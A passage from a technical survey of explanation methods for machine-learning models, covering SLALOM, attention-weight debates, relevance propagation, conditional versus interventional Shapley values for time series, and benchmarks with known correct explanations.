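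The explanations were tested on small versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 trained on reviews. The test measured how well each explanation predicted the change in output when up to ten random tokens were deleted. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. LIME, SHAP and the other methods that give one number per token performed similarly to each other, which suggests that they were close to the limit for such methods. The test somewhat favoured SLALOM because it was also fitted to texts with a few deletions.

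With 5,000 samples, an explanation took 2.0 seconds with the fast version, 3.8 with the accurate one, 3.9 with LIME and 11.6 with SHAP. Gradients and Integrated Gradients took 0.02 seconds or less.

SLALOM's advantage over a linear model also depends on which transformer is being explained. Leemann and colleagues fitted both to transformer outputs on ordinary random texts from the ten-word vocabulary. For a one-layer BERT, the mean squared error was 0.26 with the linear model and 0.07 with SLALOM. For a one-layer GPT-2, the difference was smaller, with errors of 0.20 and 0.17.

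SLALOM's weighted average also has limits. The earlier model f = 2g − 3ng gives "not good" a score of −1, which SLALOM cannot produce because an average of the single-word scores, 0 and 2, lies between them. SLALOM also gives "not good" and "good not" the same output. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases.

Users who want one number per word can differentiate SLALOM with respect to each token's presence. The derivative is aᵢ(vᵢ − F), which gives +0.94 for "good" and −0.94 for "not" in the example. Leemann and colleagues drop F and rank words by vᵢ exp(sᵢ), which gives 2 for "good" and −9 for "not". Dropping F can put the words in a different order from the one the exact derivative gives.

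### Explanations of a single text

A defender of LIME could reply that it isn't meant to describe the whole function. LIME fits an additive model to one text and copies of it with words removed, and a curved function can be nearly straight over a short distance. The impossibility proof concerns all texts at once, so it doesn't rule out a good fit around a single text. For example, an additive model with the right offset fits "not good" and both of its one-word copies.

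SLALOM's formula shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a model follows it exactly and we delete a set R of tokens that together hold a share A of the attention weight. The output changes by

$$F(t) - F(t_{\setminus R}) = \frac{1}{1-A}\sum_{i \in R} a_i\big(v_i - F(t)\big)$$

Although the sum is additive, the factor in front of it makes the total effect non-additive. If ten tokens each hold 1% of the weight, deleting them together has 1.1 times the summed effect of deleting each one separately. If they each hold 5%, it has 1.9 times the summed effect. The local reply is therefore reasonable for a few minor words in a long text, but poor for short texts and for the most influential words, which are the ones users care about and removal tests delete.

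The reply also weakens one reason for choosing these methods. Han and colleagues recommended methods that are guaranteed to recover the model when it is linear. If transformers are almost never linear in their tokens, that guarantee rarely applies to them.

It would help to state which changes each explanation is supposed to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and an error tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within that tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the altered inputs. Under this definition, a set of word scores could be faithful for deleting single words but not for deleting several together. Most classifiers would fail the training condition in both cases because they were not trained on texts with missing words.

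### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers have long displayed attention weights as heatmaps of the words that mattered, because the model already computes the weights and they are positive and sum to one. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the heatmaps do show which words mattered. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along, with a single attention layer on top.

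Attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and by gradient and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

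Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else in the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. For many texts, a search found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network is responsible, because its vector at each position can contain information from the whole text. In a simpler model that doesn't mix information across positions, attention agreed with gradients much better, with average correlations from 0.48 to 0.84.

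Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their altered weights, which were set by hand separately for each text rather than produced by a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention barely helped on some of the datasets. On news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights there had little effect.

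They then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while making attention as different as possible from the original. This worked, although the weights could not move as far as when they were set by hand. On film reviews, the imitating model's F1 of 0.906 was as good as the original's, and its attention was clearly different.

To test whether the original weights were better than the imitator's, they gave each set to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. Three of the four datasets showed a similar pattern. In the fourth, which concerned types of anaemia, the imitator's weights did as well as the original ones.

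The last experiment shows that trained attention picks out informative words, but not that the original model relied on them, because a different network made the predictions in that experiment. The imitators are evidence against treating attention as the only faithful explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this. They suggest that attention may still be useful to people who want a plausible explanation.

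Later work found that the result depends on the task and the training. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that imitators with different attention are harder to find for classifiers that also learn to predict masked words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the imitation method failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of this evidence comes from classifiers. It may not apply to models that generate text.

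### Weights without a sign

Attention weights don't show whether a word raises or lowers the score, a simpler defect that this dispute largely left out. In the SLALOM example, "good" and "not" have weights of ¼ and ¾, both positive, although one raises the score and the other lowers it. The weights correspond to a word's importance in SLALOM and omit its value.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this misleads. Their test removes the input with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction moves in the direction the score's sign implies. A positive score counts as a violation if removing the input raises confidence. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input.

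| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

In the first row, the input with the most attention worked against the prediction in roughly a third of cases. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that weight, removed most of these violations. The gradient's sign accounts for only part of the improvement, because its size also helps by changing which input ranks highest.

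Liu and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the problem, since explanations with and without violations got very similar scores on both. The violation test is also narrow, because it checks one input per example and, like the sign check that Lyu and colleagues discuss, favours leave-one-out. The Shapley values for "not good" would pass it even though "good" has a positive score, because "not" has the larger score and the correct sign.

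### Passing relevance back through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the whole network, not just the attention weights. It starts with the output score and passes it backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it. In a linear layer, each input gets a share proportional to its contribution to the sum. The aim is to keep the total relevance the same at every layer, so that the relevance of the tokens adds up to the output score.

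Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced a version called CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the vectors. This ignores how the model computes each token's weight. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) added rules for the missing steps.

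When two quantities are multiplied together, each receives half of the relevance of the product. Relevance that reaches the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the scores zᵢ:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

The subtraction accounts for the fact that raising one token's weight lowers all the others. The rule comes from a linear approximation of the softmax at the current input.

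Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, need different treatment. A straight-line approximation at the current input would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant term and leave almost none for the tokens. AttnLRP approximates around zero instead, and the resulting rule passes relevance through unchanged, as CP-LRP already did.

AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on the language model Llama 2 7B by removing tokens from film reviews, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the gap between the two output curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and Integrated Gradients 1.23. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all layers, scored −0.64, worse than a random order.

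*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the halving rule. The scores depend partly on how the program groups a multiplication, even though the grouping doesn't change the result. Take x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives half the output, 12, to x₃ and 6 to each of the other inputs. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets the 12 instead. Removing any one input changes the output by 24 in both cases. In a small attention network without softmax, the attributions from two orders of multiplication had a correlation of only 0.79.

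Passing relevance through the softmax also seems to make scores less accurate for single deletions. For BERT on short film-review sentences, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP's. On full-length reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. AttnLRP still had the best removal-curve score on the short sentences, at 0.83, compared with 0.78 for leave-one-out. Removal curves measure what happens as words are removed one after another, and in a model that takes averages, a word's effect changes as the words around it are removed. You et al. use leave-one-out as their reference, but it describes only the first deletion.

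Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the position information in the embeddings, so some relevance is lost and the total is no longer conserved. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that training software already keeps, so it doesn't need a new version for each architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a form of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series.

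### Scoring words together

All these methods except SLALOM return one number per word, and SLALOM's two numbers still belong to individual words. A more direct way to handle "not good" is to score the pair too. In the model f = 2g − 3ng, "good" gets 2, "not" gets 0 and the pair gets −3. These three scores describe the function completely. You et al. cite a theoretical result from 2025 that no method that scores inputs one at a time can faithfully explain polynomial functions of correlated inputs, which is an argument for scoring groups.

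The obstacle is the number of groups. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so methods for long prompts, such as SPEX, have to assume that only a few groups matter and search for those. Pair scores still need a baseline. In the SLALOM example, the pair's score is the output for "not good" minus the outputs for each word alone, plus the output for an empty text, which SLALOM does not define. If we set that output to 0, the pair's score is −0.75. If we set it to 0.75, the score is 0, meaning the two words do not interact.

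## Why correlated measurements make credit ambiguous in time series

Attribution can be difficult in time series even when the model simply copies one measurement to its output. A patient's heart rate at 10:01 largely predicts the rate at 10:02, which is called autocorrelation. The data therefore contain few cases where one reading changes while its neighbours stay the same, so training does little to determine how the model behaves in those cases.

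Suppose a model receives two measurements, x₁ and then x₂, and outputs f = x₂. Both measurements have a mean of zero, and x₂ is 0.8 times x₁ plus independent noise. In the case we want to explain, both equal 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the attributions must divide a difference of 1 between the two measurements.

### Two Shapley values for one output

There are two common ways to define v(S), the output when only the inputs in S are present, with S̄ standing for the missing inputs:

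$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values fill in the missing inputs from other cases in the data, regardless of the inputs in S. Conditional (or on-manifold) Shapley values fill them in only with values that occur together with the inputs in S. The manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie.

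| Inputs present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two definitions differ only when x₁ is present alone. Across all cases x₂ averages 0, but across cases with x₁ = 1 it averages 0.8. Under the interventional definition, x₁ never adds anything, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Under the conditional definition, x₁ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.4, and x₂ gets the remaining 0.6.

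Conditional credit spreads further as the series gets longer. If we add an earlier measurement x₀ that is also 1 and predicts x₁ in the same way, the conditional values for x₀, x₁ and x₂ are about 0.21, 0.29 and 0.49, while the interventional values are 0, 0 and 1. With 48 almost perfectly correlated readings, each would get close to 1/48 of the conditional credit, even if the model used only the last. This ambiguity arises within a single fixed model, unlike the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues found across retrained models.

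### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional expectation but estimate it with an interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional version is the correct one. They distinguish a real-world property, such as a patient's heart rate, from the number a program receives as input. Changing the heart rate in a monitor's input doesn't change the patient, so the other inputs stay the same. To learn how an input affects the output, we should therefore vary it without adjusting the others.

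The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, an exact copy of x₁. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two inputs, while interventional Shapley values give x₂ zero. They also tested both definitions on linear models, including some fitted to smartphone motion data, and found larger errors for conditional values. But the test is circular, because they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model.

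The opposing view is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs should not affect its explanation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty for responding to the sex input. The new network was just as accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero. The two networks' conditional values were similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a bias that remains in the predictions.

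Another of their experiments resembles a fault detector for 20 sensors. In normal cases, every sensor gives a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In faulty cases, the first five sensors read the opposite value. The detector classified every case correctly, so an explanation of a fault should rank those five sensors highest. Interventional values failed to rank them highest in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation mixes readings from different cases, which makes sensors disagree and so creates artificial faults.

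In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model and interventional values are better. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the data than about any one model. Chen and colleagues simulated this second case with 40 relevant genes out of 1,000 and a linear model that tends to use only a few genes from any correlated group. Ranking by conditional values recovered more of the relevant genes. Interventional values worked about as well with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of hours.

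Credit for unused inputs can still mislead. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received conditional credit in a model of five-year mortality that did not use it. Including body mass index in the explanation also lowered the scores of the inputs the model used, just as adding x₀ lowered the score of x₂.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, a 2023 reply, argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It splits each value into a direct effect and an indirect effect through correlated inputs. In the two-measurement example, the 0.4 for x₁ is entirely indirect. Reporting the two parts separately would keep readers from mistaking the 0.4 for evidence that the model uses x₁.

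In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) proposed a compromise between conditional and interventional values. Their method, ManifoldShap, varies inputs in the interventional way but discards combinations outside a chosen region, such as the one where most of the data lie. They tested it on a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, an input whose correlation with x₁ is 0.85. Conditional values ranked x₂ first in more than 30% of 500 cases, ManifoldShap in 4% and interventional values in none. They then changed the model only outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data. Interventional values now ranked x₂ first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap in about 10%. A smaller region gives more protection against odd behaviour away from the data, but it makes ManifoldShap a less accurate measure of what changing an input does.

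The two definitions agree if the inputs are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest describing the input in terms of independent quantities. In a time series, we can replace each reading with the part that earlier readings did not predict. For x₂ this is e = x₂ − 0.8x₁, which equals 0.2 in the example. The model becomes 0.8x₁ + e, and both definitions give 0.8 to x₁ and 0.2 to e. This is a reasonable account of when the information arrived, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a faulty input, because the original model does not use x₁.

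### TimeSHAP and the choice of software

Recent releases of widely used SHAP software, such as TreeSHAP, use the interventional definition by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The package *shapr* (2025) computes conditional values and includes a method for time series. People may find the less realistic calculations easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one such variant clearest. It fills in every missing input independently of the others, which makes impossible combinations more common.

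TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues introduced in 2021 for recurrent networks, adapts SHAP to sequences. It can score a variable over the whole sequence, all variables at one time step, or one variable at one time step, and it prunes the sequence to reduce computation. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) class it as an interventional method because it replaces missing parts with zeros. For f = x₂, this gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Scoring whole time steps or windows creates fewer artificial jumps between neighbouring readings, but a jump can still occur wherever a present part meets a missing one.

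Papillon and colleagues show that a method can easily score badly on a benchmark just because it uses a different definition of Shapley values. They built synthetic movement data for which they could calculate both interventional and conditional Shapley values, and measured error as one minus the correlation with the correct values. On one dataset, filling with zeros had an error of 0.00 against the interventional values and 0.25 against the conditional ones. Earlier benchmarks graded every method against conditional values, including methods that estimate interventional ones.

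Conditional values are also harder to compute because they require a model of how the inputs depend on each other. The best learned model in that benchmark had errors of 0.10 to 0.16 for time windows on the three non-periodic datasets, but 0.76 and 0.87 on the two periodic ones. In periodic data, every window carries the same information, so the correct scores are nearly equal and their order means little. When body joints were scored instead of time windows, the errors on the periodic datasets fell to 0.19 and 0.22.

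The method used to fill in deleted cells can reverse a comparison between explanations. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) ranked the cells of forecasting inputs by Shapley values and by PAX-TS, which measures the effect of small local changes. It then deleted cells in ranked order and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. The Shapley ranking did better in 24 of 27 runs when deleted cells were replaced with averages, but in only three when they were replaced with values predicted from the remaining cells.

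### Two conditions and three test models

A July 2026 paper, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, proposes a criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. The model's graph has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all other inputs and forecasts are given. The explanation's graph has an arrow from each input whose score exceeds a threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if both graphs imply the same conditional independences.

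The paper reduces this to two conditions:

- **On-manifold evaluation:** two models that agree wherever data can occur must get identical attributions.
- **Conditional separation:** an input must get zero if the output is independent of it given the other inputs.

Frye and colleagues require on-manifold evaluation. Conditional separation resembles what Janzing and colleagues require, that an unused input get no credit. Conditional Shapley values meet the first condition but violate the second, since they give x₁ 0.4 instead of the required zero. Interventional values give x₁ zero in that example, but they depend on what the model does away from the data.

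Three small forecasters test these conditions:

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_2=\beta x_2+\gamma x_1,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

For f₁ and f₂, x₂ equals δx₁ plus noise. By the paper's criterion, x₁ should get zero in f₁ and a positive score in f₂. For f₃, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly, so the bracket is always zero and f₃ makes the same forecasts as f₁. The paper therefore expects x₁ to get zero again. These are the scores for x₁, averaged over many inputs:

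| Method | f₁ (expected 0) | f₂ (expected above 0) | f₃ (expected 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Input gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

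KernelSHAP is the standard sampling version of SHAP, and Temporal Integrated Gradients is a variant of Integrated Gradients. ShapTime and TS-MULE are explanation methods for time series. None of the eight methods gives the expected result for all three models.

The first column contradicts part of the paper's theory. According to the proof sketch, both interventional and conditional SHAP give x₁ credit in a model like f₁, but KernelSHAP gives it 0.00. The 0.00 is mathematically correct, because an interventional calculation cannot give credit to an input the model does not use. The detailed proof is instead about the change in the expected forecast when only x₁ is given, which KernelSHAP does not compute. If γ = −2βδ, this change has the same size but opposite sign for f₁ and f₂, so its size does not distinguish them.

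Whether a method passes also depends on the threshold. TS-MULE fails on f₁ with a score of 0.01, while Dynamask, a method that learns which inputs to mask, passes on f₂ with the same score. Both results are consistent with a threshold of exactly zero, but any sampling error would then count as a dependency.

### When one measurement determines the other

The test of f₃ has a more basic problem. If x₂ = δx₁ exactly, then each measurement determines the other. Given x₂, the forecast does not depend on x₁, so the paper omits the arrow from x₁. But given x₁, the forecast does not depend on x₂ either, so the definition also removes the arrow from x₂, which the paper's diagram keeps. The definition therefore gives no explanation for a forecast that varies with both measurements.

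Changing the definition to keep x₂ would not help. On these data, f₁ makes the same forecasts as βδx₁, a model that reads only x₁. On-manifold evaluation requires the same attributions for both models, so any rule that credits only x₂ in f₁ must also credit only x₂ in βδx₁. Only behaviour away from the data can show which measurement a model reads, and on-manifold evaluation excludes that evidence.

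Conditional separation also conflicts with completeness here, because complete attributions cannot all be zero unless the forecast equals the baseline output. Conditional Shapley values are complete and give each measurement half the credit. This is reasonable for two perfect substitutes, but it violates conditional separation.

Under this criterion, a tiny amount of noise in x₂ can also change whether a score counts as correct. The positive scores in the last column count as errors when there is no noise, but with even a little, the forecast of f₃ depends on x₁ given x₂, and the same scores would count as correct. A criterion based on the strength of each dependency would avoid this jump, because the effect of the extra term in f₃ shrinks smoothly as the noise decreases.

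Part of the result holds without the graph. When x₂ is an exact multiple of x₁, f₁ and f₃ make identical forecasts, but KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods give them different attributions. These methods' scores therefore depend on behaviour that cannot be observed in the data. The evidence for ShapTime and TS-MULE is less clear, because their scores for f₁ may reflect the noisy data as well as the model.

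Whether this dependence is a defect depends on how the explanation will be used. Suppose two sensors always agree when they work, and compare the models x₂ and x₂ + 5(x₂ − x₁). Both output 1 when both sensors read 1. If the first sensor fails and reads 0, the model x₂ still outputs 1 but the other outputs 6. An engineer preparing for sensor faults needs an explanation that distinguishes these models, while a doctor interpreting readings from working sensors may not. If the doctor only needs to know how much the two readings contributed together, the software can score them as a pair. In the earlier example with f = x₂, the pair gets a score of 1 under both definitions.

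## Experiments in which the right explanation is known in advance

An explanation is much easier to check when only certain inputs can carry information about the output. In a known-answer experiment, researchers build such data, train an accurate model on it, and compare each explanation with the known positions of the informative inputs. Precision is the share of highlighted inputs that are informative, and recall is the share of informative inputs that are highlighted. For example, if ten of 100 readings are informative and an explanation highlights eight readings, four of which are informative, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.4.

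### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used one of the simplest tasks of this kind. A network reads a sequence of random numbers, each in one of two slots. Two numbers are in the first slot and all the others are in the second. The network has to add the two numbers in the first slot, or in another version subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. They trained 50 LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on each version, and all of them made almost no errors.

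A correct explanation puts all its weight on the two numbers that matter. These are the average shares that they received:

| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out, with zero as the baseline | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| LRP, relevance halved | 54.1% | 42.3% |

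Gradient × input multiplies the slope for each input by that input's value. Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's internal state into one input's contribution and everything else's. The two versions of LRP differ in how they treat an LSTM's gates, which multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. One version gives all the relevance to the signal, while the other splits it equally between the signal and the gate, a rule that AttnLRP later used for products in transformers.

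Two methods passed the test on addition but failed the harder one on subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters. Arras and colleagues suspect that leave-one-out failed because the network had always seen two relevant numbers in training and responded oddly when one was missing. The problem may be wider, because every step in the training data contained exactly one non-zero number, so blanking any step, even an irrelevant one, gives the network an input it has never seen. About three quarters of leave-one-out's attribution went to irrelevant steps.

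*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), by the same group, extends the idea to images. It tests explanations of a model that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. Different questions about the same scene concern different objects, so a correct explanation has to change with the question. One measure is the share of total attribution that falls on the relevant objects. Another counts how many of the N top-ranked pixels lie on those objects, where N is the number of pixels the objects contain. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) includes both measures in a software package that generates time series with planted patterns.

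### A grid of 2,500 cells

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced the founding benchmark for time series. Each example is a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. One of seven random processes generates the background, such as Gaussian noise, an autoregressive series (in which each value depends on earlier ones) or a noisy wave. In most of the datasets, the researchers then add 1 to every cell of a chosen region for one class and subtract 1 for the other.

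The region can be a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moves between examples, a few variables over most of the time steps, or most variables over a few time steps. In some datasets the class depends on the position of the region instead of its values. Combining ten such layouts with seven background processes gives 70 datasets.

Ismail and colleagues compared ten explanation methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, several versions of SHAP and several kinds of removal. They tested the methods on two kinds of LSTM, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides small filters along the series. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy. As a control, they shuffled the scores from a randomly chosen method.

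A model can be accurate without using every informative cell. With Gaussian noise, the sum of any three informative cells is enough to classify about 96% of the examples correctly, and the larger boxes contain more than 875 such cells. A perfect explanation of a model that used only three of them would have a recall of less than 1%.

Ismail and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting cells by their scores. They select the highest-scoring cells that together hold a given share of the total score, such as 10% or 20%, and calculate

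$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{\text{selected and informative}} R}{\sum_{\text{selected}} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{selected and informative}} R}{\sum_{\text{informative}} R}$$

where R is a cell's score. An informative cell with a score of zero doesn't lower this recall, which is right if the model ignores the cell. But if the model does use the cell, the same formula hides the explanation's mistake.

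The methods often found the informative time steps but tended to give high scores to nearly all 50 variables at those steps, so recall for variables was very high and precision very low. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of explanation method, and in many cases the methods did about as well as the random ranking. For LSTMs, removing the highest-ranked cells lowered accuracy no more clearly than removing cells in a random order, although a steep fall in accuracy was a poor guide to precision and recall.

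When an ordinary image network processed the same data as a picture, its gradients did pick out the informative variables. Explanations of a TCN were also clear when handwritten digits were fed in as one series of 784 values, but not when they were split into two series of 392 or 28 series of 28. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when time and variables are mixed, but they do not establish the mathematical reason. They also warn against simply treating time series as images, because this may make the models less accurate.

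### Scoring the moment before the variable

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, takes any explanation method and uses it repeatedly. It first sets all the variables at step t to zero, recomputes the explanation and adds up how much every score changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s}\big|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X_{\setminus t})\big|$$

R_{i,s} is the score of variable i at step s, and X_{\t} is the input without step t. At steps where Δ exceeds a threshold, the procedure then masks one variable at a time and measures the change in the same way. A cell's final score is its time score multiplied by its variable score.

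This takes a lot more computation. If a tenth of the 50 steps exceed the threshold, the procedure needs 50 explanations for the steps and 250 for the variables. A version that scores each step and each variable only once needs 100 explanations in total.

For a TCN and a box in the middle of the grid, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for gradients from 0.331 to 0.399. For a moving box, rescaling raised it from 0.225 to 0.335. A version of SHAP without rescaling scored 0.344 and 0.288, so rescaled gradients did best on both layouts, but their scores were still low. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, perhaps because the noise it adds also changes the scores from one run to the next.

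The benchmark also favors the remedy. The version that needs less computation multiplies a time step's score by a variable's score, so a cell can score high as long as its step matters for some variable and its variable matters at some time. If heart rate matters only at 3:00 and temperature only at 9:00, heart rate at 9:00 also gets a high score. This error can't arise when the informative cells form a single rectangle, as they do in most of the benchmark's layouts.

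### Time-series results in 2026

Scores on known-answer tests have improved a great deal for single-variable series. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on transformers that classify series by short planted patterns. The paper's own method, also called CoLaX, learns which patterns recur in the data and how their relevance depends on the rest of the series. It then calculates Shapley values for whole segments by running the classifier with segments replaced. Its average area under the precision–recall curve across four datasets was 0.888, where 1 is perfect. The next-best method, ShapeX, averaged 0.685, and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.314.

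The best score fell to 0.535 when Zhang and colleagues added a second variable by combining two of the single-variable datasets, so finding the right variable still seems to be hard. The four single-variable datasets come from earlier work, but in two of them the same pattern occurs in different contexts, which is the problem CoLaX is meant to solve. CoLaX also has an advantage over Integrated Gradients because it can learn the planted patterns from the training data before it explains anything.

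All these scores are valid only if the classifier uses the planted pattern. Baer warns that the procedure for generating the data can leave other differences between the classes. Suppose one class gets an upward pulse and the other an oscillation around zero, and the software shifts every series to have a mean of zero. The pulse raises the mean of its series, so the shift pushes the rest of that series below zero. A classifier could then tell the classes apart using only values outside the planted segment, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would get a low score.

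One way to avoid this problem is to take the right explanation from the model instead of the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start with computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings. They turn each bird's outline into a time series of up to 1,251 steps by recording each point's distance from the centre. To learn how much a wing matters, they remove it from the drawing, compute the new series and measure the change in the classifier's output. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered series stay within the training distribution.

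None of the methods matched these answers closely. RISE, which runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the input, did best, with 0.52 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.44, two versions of a segment-level SHAP method scored 0.39 and 0.42, and KernelSHAP scored 0.01. KernelSHAP may have done badly partly because it was set to score each time step separately and given few background examples. The classifier was also weak, with an F1 of 0.63. The answers are still correct, because they describe what the classifier actually does, but a better classifier might be easier or harder to explain.

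Taking the right explanation from the model also requires choosing which change to the input to measure. Removing one bird part is a form of leave-one-out, which favours methods that mask segments. For a model of tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each input by a hundredth of its range. The effect of such a small change is almost equal to the slope and, as expected, gradients scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients.

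### Shortcuts planted in real text

Real text contains shortcuts, but nobody has a complete list of those that a given model uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) therefore added their own. They took two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and added 20% more examples. The added examples were copies of real texts with invented tokens inserted at random positions, and their labels depended only on those tokens.

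In the simplest shortcut, the token "#0" or "#1" gives the label. In another, that token gives the label only if a third special token is also present. In the last, both tokens appear and their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues included shortcuts with several tokens because real shortcuts often involve several. They cite film-review classifiers that look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

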